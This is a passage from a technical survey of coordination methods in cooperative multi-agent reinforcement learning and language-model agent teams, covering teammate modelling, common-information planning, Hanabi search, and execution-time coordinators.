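Some researchers build the model in instead of waiting for it to emerge. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, add one to QMIX. Each agent shifts the coordinates in its own observation to estimate what a teammate can see, and keeps a running summary of that estimated view. It combines this summary with a learned "belief" about the teammate to predict the teammate's action. One of the training losses is

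$$L = -\log \hat{\pi}_{ij}(a_j)$$

where $\hat{\pi}_{ij}(a_j)$ is the probability that agent $i$ gave to the action $a_j$ that teammate $j$ actually took. The true actions are available only in training. During execution, the agent makes its predictions from local observations, selects the teammates that seem most relevant, and uses its beliefs about them to compute its own action values.

Wu and colleagues report the best or nearly the best results in most of their tests, which include SMAC, SMACv2 and MPE. If ordinary QMIX agents already modelled their teammates this well, adding a teammate model should have made little difference. The gains are therefore weak evidence that ordinary agents don't, although the extra networks and losses might have helped for other reasons.

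*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses labels supplied by the environment to train a separate network, which outputs the probability of each teammate intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion in Overcooked. In such a system, the designer knows where the teammate model is because they built it in, but this is not evidence that a standard VDN, QMIX or MAPPO agent has one.

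The location of a built-in concept also affects whether switching it on or off can change agents' behaviour. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) puts "cooperation concepts" in the mixing network, where they depend on the global state. A person can switch a concept on or off and see how the team value changes. But each agent chooses actions using its own action values, so switching a concept after training can't change what the agents do.

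*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the concepts inside each agent's value network. The agent extracts the concepts from its own history, and its action values depend on that history only through them. During training, another network combines all the agents' concepts into a summary and learns to reconstruct the global state from it, a team version of the auxiliary state prediction described earlier. The summary also determines how much weight each agent gives to each of its concepts. As the formulas are written, an agent therefore needs its teammates' current concepts to act, which would require communication during execution.

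## When is coordination computed during execution instead?

Agents can plan jointly while they act if they share some information. Each agent can run the same calculation on that information, arrive at the same joint plan and carry out its own part.

### Planning from what everyone knows

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) divides what an agent knows into *common information*, which all the agents have, and private information. It introduces an imaginary coordinator that sees only the common information and gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action.

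The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every agent has the common information and can work out all the prescriptions, then apply its own. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of separate strategies has an equivalent coordinator's strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

For example, suppose that both agents in the left-right game can see a lamp. It shows whether the day is clear, when agent 2's signal is right 90% of the time, or foggy, when it is right 70% of the time. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each state of the lamp. These are the expected returns of the two most important pairs:

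| Lamp | Both go left | Both follow what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | **9** |
| Foggy | **8** | 7 |

The best plan is to follow on clear days and go left on foggy ones. If both are equally common, this plan earns 8.5 on average, while either arrangement on its own earns 8. The coordinator evaluates 32 pairs of prescriptions in total. A planner that compared complete strategies would evaluate 256 pairs, because each agent can face four combinations of lamp and private observation. Nayyar and colleagues give the same totals for a similar example.

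Ties still require a convention, such as using whichever of the best pairs comes first in a fixed list.

The agents could do this calculation beforehand and store the answer for each state of the lamp as a compiled joint plan. In longer tasks there may be too many possible common histories to prepare for, and planning only for the one that occurs can take less computation. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) uses the virtual coordinator in this way.

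### One step of the calculation

Over several time steps, the coordinator maintains a probability distribution $\Pi$ over the environment's state and everyone's private information. It chooses the list of prescriptions $\gamma$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

$$V_t(\Pi) = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + V_{t+1}(\Pi') \mid \Pi, \gamma \,\big]$$

Here $\Pi'$ is the distribution after the agents' latest moves, or anything else they now share, have become common information.

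Suppose the agents play two rounds on a foggy day. The correct side and agent 2's signal stay the same. Between rounds the agents see each other's moves but not the reward. At first, the common information gives left a probability of 50%. The coordinator compares these options for the first round:

- **Both go left.** They earn 8. Their moves reveal nothing, since they would have gone left in any case. The probability stays at 50% and the second round is again worth 8, for a total of 16.
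- **Both follow what they see.** They earn 7. Agent 1's move shows everyone which side is correct, so both go there in the second round and earn 10, for a total of 17.

No other pair of first-round prescriptions yields more than 17, so following is the best choice in the first of two rounds. It would be a worse choice if there were only one round.

The information in a move depends on the prescription behind it. If agent 1's prescription was "go to the correct side", a move to the left proves that left is correct, but if it was "go left", the same move gives no information about which side is correct. Both agents know both prescriptions, so they draw the same conclusion. In ordinary CTDE, agents have to learn over many episodes what their teammates' moves mean.

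The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of private situations. With 20 actions and ten possible private situations, one agent has 20¹⁰ prescriptions, or about 10 trillion. In *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, Sokota (2020) explains that conditioning on common knowledge lets a team act like a single agent but requires exponentially more computation. Sokota's approximate method found an optimal joint policy in most runs on two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions.

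The approach also needs the agents to receive common information during the episode. If they share only a clock, the coordinator learns nothing as they act, so it could just as well compute its whole plan in advance.

### Common knowledge in a learning algorithm

Agents with partial views often share some knowledge without communicating. If two stalkers can see each other and know each other's sight range, each can work out which zealots are visible to both. A zealot that only one of them can see is not part of their common knowledge.

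*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces MACKRL, which trains controllers that take such common knowledge as input. A controller either selects a joint action for a pair of agents or lets each agent follow its own policy. Schroeder de Witt (2021) explains in *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the choice depends on whether the pair's common knowledge is informative enough to coordinate on.

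During execution, both agents run the same controller on the same input, so they compute the same joint action without exchanging messages. If the controller chooses at random, they also need the same random numbers, which they could generate from a seed fixed before the episode. This lets them correlate their random choices, which agents with separate policies normally can't do.

MACKRL outperformed strong baselines in a matrix game and in StarCraft II battles. It has approximate versions for larger teams, and it tolerated some noise in the observations. Noise is especially dangerous for this method because if only one of two stalkers believes that both can see a zealot, they give the controller different inputs and may carry out halves of different joint actions.

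MACKRL's controllers are trained networks that do no lookahead. But each agent computes its teammate's action along with its own, which standard VDN, QMIX and MAPPO agents don't have to do.

### Searching during a game of Hanabi

Lerer and colleagues introduced SPARTA, a search method for cooperative games, in 2020. It raised the best average score in two-player Hanabi from 24.08 to 24.61, closing more than half of the gap to the maximum of 25. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) lists SPARTA, applied to a policy trained with SAD, as the best Hanabi self-play method at the time.

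The players start with a *blueprint*, a joint policy trained in advance that all of them know. In the simpler version of SPARTA, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint. On each turn, the searching player does the following:

1. It updates the set of hands that it might be holding. As *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes, it removes every history that contradicts public knowledge or in which the blueprint would have chosen different actions.
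2. It samples hands from this set and simulates the rest of the game after each possible move, with everyone following the blueprint.
3. It makes the move with the highest average score.

This player uses both a teammate model and lookahead. The model is exact because the player has its partner's actual policy. With an unfamiliar partner, the model could lead the player to rule out its own true hand.

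The same thing can happen if both players search independently, because a partner's move may come from its own search instead of the blueprint. In the multi-agent version, all players therefore run the same search using their common knowledge, so each can reproduce what the others computed. They return to the blueprint when this search would take too much computation.

The computation a search needs depends largely on how much information is hidden. In Hanabi, a hand has five cards of up to 25 kinds, so there are at most 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possible hands. In the two-player game neither hand is common knowledge, so a joint search may have to consider close to 100 trillion pairs of hands. Searching deeper also takes much more computation. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) estimates that looking two moves ahead, one for each player, would mean comparing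 about 20²⁰ joint policies, because the second player's plan needs a reply to each of about 20 first moves and there are about 20 options for each reply.

That paper avoids the comparison by continuing to train the blueprint's network during the game, starting from the current situation. In tests of 2,000 games each, this method scored higher than the corresponding version of SPARTA, whether one or both players searched. The gains were larger in a harder variant of Hanabi with fewer hints, especially when both players searched. In ordinary Hanabi, the blueprint leaves little room for improvement.

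### Copies of a language model with a shared scene

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested whether copies of one language model can divide up work without communicating. The copies received the same prompt apart from a line naming each agent's role, such as "Leader" or "Follower". The researchers compared several ways of reasoning, including these two:

- *Theory of Mind* agents write down a belief about the other agents, predict their next actions and choose the best response.
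- *Theory of Scene* agents write down whether their roles already divide the work and whether each target needs one agent or all of them. They then write a plan for the team and take their own part.

Neither method involves training on the tasks. In the first benchmark, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, and they choose simultaneously at each step. To take a "competitive" target, exactly one agent has to choose it, while a "cooperative" target requires both to choose it at the same step. In GovSim, five agents harvest a shared resource that doubles after each round, up to 100 units, and collapses if it falls below 5. The third benchmark is a version of Overcooked.

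The table gives success rates for DivvyBench, the percentage of the 12 rounds that the resource survived for GovSim, and the number of dishes relative to ReAct for Overcooked. In ReAct, agents reason about the task without predicting each other.

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | GovSim | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 26.5 | 1.00 |
| Theory of Mind | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 32.2 | 1.41 |
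| Theory of Mind, with the scene questions added | 88.7 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 39.1 | 1.66 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 85.2 | 1.67 |

Theory of Scene's advantage was large in DivvyBench and GovSim, but in Overcooked it almost disappeared once Theory of Mind agents also answered the questions about the scene.

Predicting a copy of oneself can easily backfire. If each agent expects the other to take the red ball, both may switch to the blue one and collide there. After the first step, Theory of Mind agents predicted their partner's choice correctly about 92% of the time with cooperative targets, but only about 31% of the time with competitive ones.

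Identical agents also face a mathematical limit. If two agents choose independently from the same probabilities over eight targets, they pick different targets at most 7/8 of the time. Taking all eight competitive targets in the minimum of four steps therefore succeeds with probability at most

$$\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

The role labels remove this limit, much as the agent's index did in the permutation game. Without random sampling, Theory of Scene agents with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of competitive episodes, while those labelled leader and follower completed all of them.

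Much of the convention comes from the prompt, which instructs Theory of Scene agents to put the targets in a standard order, all take the first target that requires every agent, and divide the others by role. The agents still have to decide which rule applies, choose an order and work out their own share. When Yuan and colleagues showed the two agents the same targets in different orders, the agents often sorted them by name. They completed 92% of cooperative episodes, while Theory of Mind agents completed none.

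In GovSim, the five agents can together take 50 of the 100 units and let the rest grow back. In one printed example, each agent calculated that its share was 10 units. Longer runs in the harder scenarios often ended when the agents divided the whole resource in a single round instead of only the sustainable half.

### Does the written reasoning do the coordinating?

Unlike the networks in earlier sections, language-model agents write an account of how they chose. The examples from *Theory of Scene* contain a division of labour, with the leader taking one ball and the follower the next. Removing the question about what each target requires reduced success in mixed episodes from 99.3% to 18.0%. But this also removed the accompanying instructions, so the drop doesn't show that the agents' own written answers determine their choices. One could test this by changing an agent's answer from "one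 agent" to "both agents" before it writes its plan, and checking whether its choice changes to match.

There is some reason for caution about such accounts. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. Giving OpenAI's GPT-oss models more room to reason did not reliably improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. If the partner sees a different order, that choice matches the partner's only by luck.

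Researchers have also begun to train language-model teams with centralised critics. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, start from a method called MAAC, whose critic sees all the agents' histories during training. For each turn, the actors' loss is

$$-\sum_i \hat{A}_t \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

where the action $a_{i,t}$ is the agent's entire response. As in MAPPO, the critic contributes a single number, which here makes every word of the response more or less likely. The critic doesn't separately assess whether any reasoning in the response is sound.

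Chen and colleagues add a small recurrent network that summarises a structured record of what each agent has seen and been told. During training, this network also learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action. Afterwards, the critic and the prediction outputs are no longer needed, but each agent keeps using its summary. The average success rates, in percent, on four of their six tasks were:

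| Task | MAAC | Partner prediction only | Task facts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource gathering | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Bridge building | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Phone assistant | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| File management | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

All three new versions also receive the structured record, so their lead over MAAC may come partly from better-organised input. Comparing the last two columns better isolates the effect of partner prediction. Adding partner prediction raised the average on all six tasks, by 1.6 to 9.6 points, although the variation between runs was often larger than the gain. These results suggest that learning to predict a partner helps, but they don't show that an agent uses such a prediction when it acts.

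Messages are better evidence that these agents coordinate during execution. In the file-management task, one agent can read files but not change them, and the other can change files but not read them. The second agent can move or delete a file only if the first found its path in an earlier turn, so the agents must pass information as they work to succeed. They don't have to negotiate a division of labour, though, because their permissions fix who does what.

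*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) also trains a team with a critic that reads the full transcript. During execution, each agent sees its own part of the work and a running summary of the team's decisions, which lets the agents coordinate as they go. The team passed 74.6% of coding tests, compared with 61.3% for a single model, but the pass rate doesn't show how much the summary contributed.

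### An occasional signal from a coordinator

Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many teams need a source of coordination during execution. They focus on systems such as warehouse robots, where an operator already monitors the whole team. When goals and bottlenecks change, agents trained with CTDE get no team-wide information to help them realign. Lee and colleagues call this the *recoverability gap* and argue that more training can't close it, because training can't add an information channel that doesn't exist during execution.

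Their proposal is *centralised training with mixed execution* (CTME). Every $k$ steps, a coordinator observes the global state $s$ and sends each agent a signal $z_i$, such as a role or a subgoal. In between, the agents act on their own observations and the latest signal:

$$\mathbf{z} \sim \pi_C(\mathbf{z} \mid s), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, z_i)$$

If the coordinator sends only one signal, at the start, the result is CTDE with an initial assignment of roles. If the coordinator fails later, the agents can continue with the last signal they received. Lee and colleagues point out that industrial robot fleets already work similarly, with a central system that assigns orders and routes while each robot handles its own movement.

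Lee and colleagues illustrate the argument with a game in which agents have to choose different lanes. With four identical agents choosing at random, each has its lane to itself only 42% of the time. They concede that agents with different identities can learn a fixed assignment. In a second version, a hidden rule that the coordinator can see determines which agent belongs in which lane, and it changes every 25 steps. The coordinator catches every change if it sends signals at least that often. Otherwise, the agents sometimes follow outdated assignments.

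### What training can and cannot prepare for

Whether the second version needs a coordinator depends on what the agents can observe. If every assignment is equally likely and nothing the agents see depends on it, each agent has a one-in-four chance of being in the correct lane, whatever its policy, so on average one of the four chooses correctly. In that case, Lee and colleagues are correct that no amount of training would help.

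Now suppose that each agent can detect whether it is in its correct lane. The four agents could start in different lanes and all move one lane along at each step, with the agent in lane 4 going to lane 1, so that they never collide. After three steps, each would have identified its lane, either by reaching it or by ruling out the other three. All four would then be in their correct lanes for the remaining 22 of every 25 steps. Recurrent agents could learn this routine under CTDE, using memory to count steps and record which lane worked. A team can therefore recover from a change without a coordinator if its agents can detect the change and were trained on similar ones. The Overcooked agent that gave a new partner a different job midway through an episode had learned to adapt in this way.

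The routine would fail if the assignment began to change at unpredictable times, because an agent might not know when to start searching again. A coordinator that could see the assignment would handle this easily, but it would still depend on training, since it can only select behaviour that the agents have learned.

The game also doesn't show that a coordinator has to do the planning, because an operator could broadcast the current assignment and each agent could look up its own lane. In a harder task, the operator could broadcast the positions of all the robots and blockages, and every robot could compute the same new routes and follow its own, as in the common-information approach. A central coordinator avoids this duplicated computation and the risk that two robots compute different routes. In either case, the team recovers because new information reaches the agents during execution.
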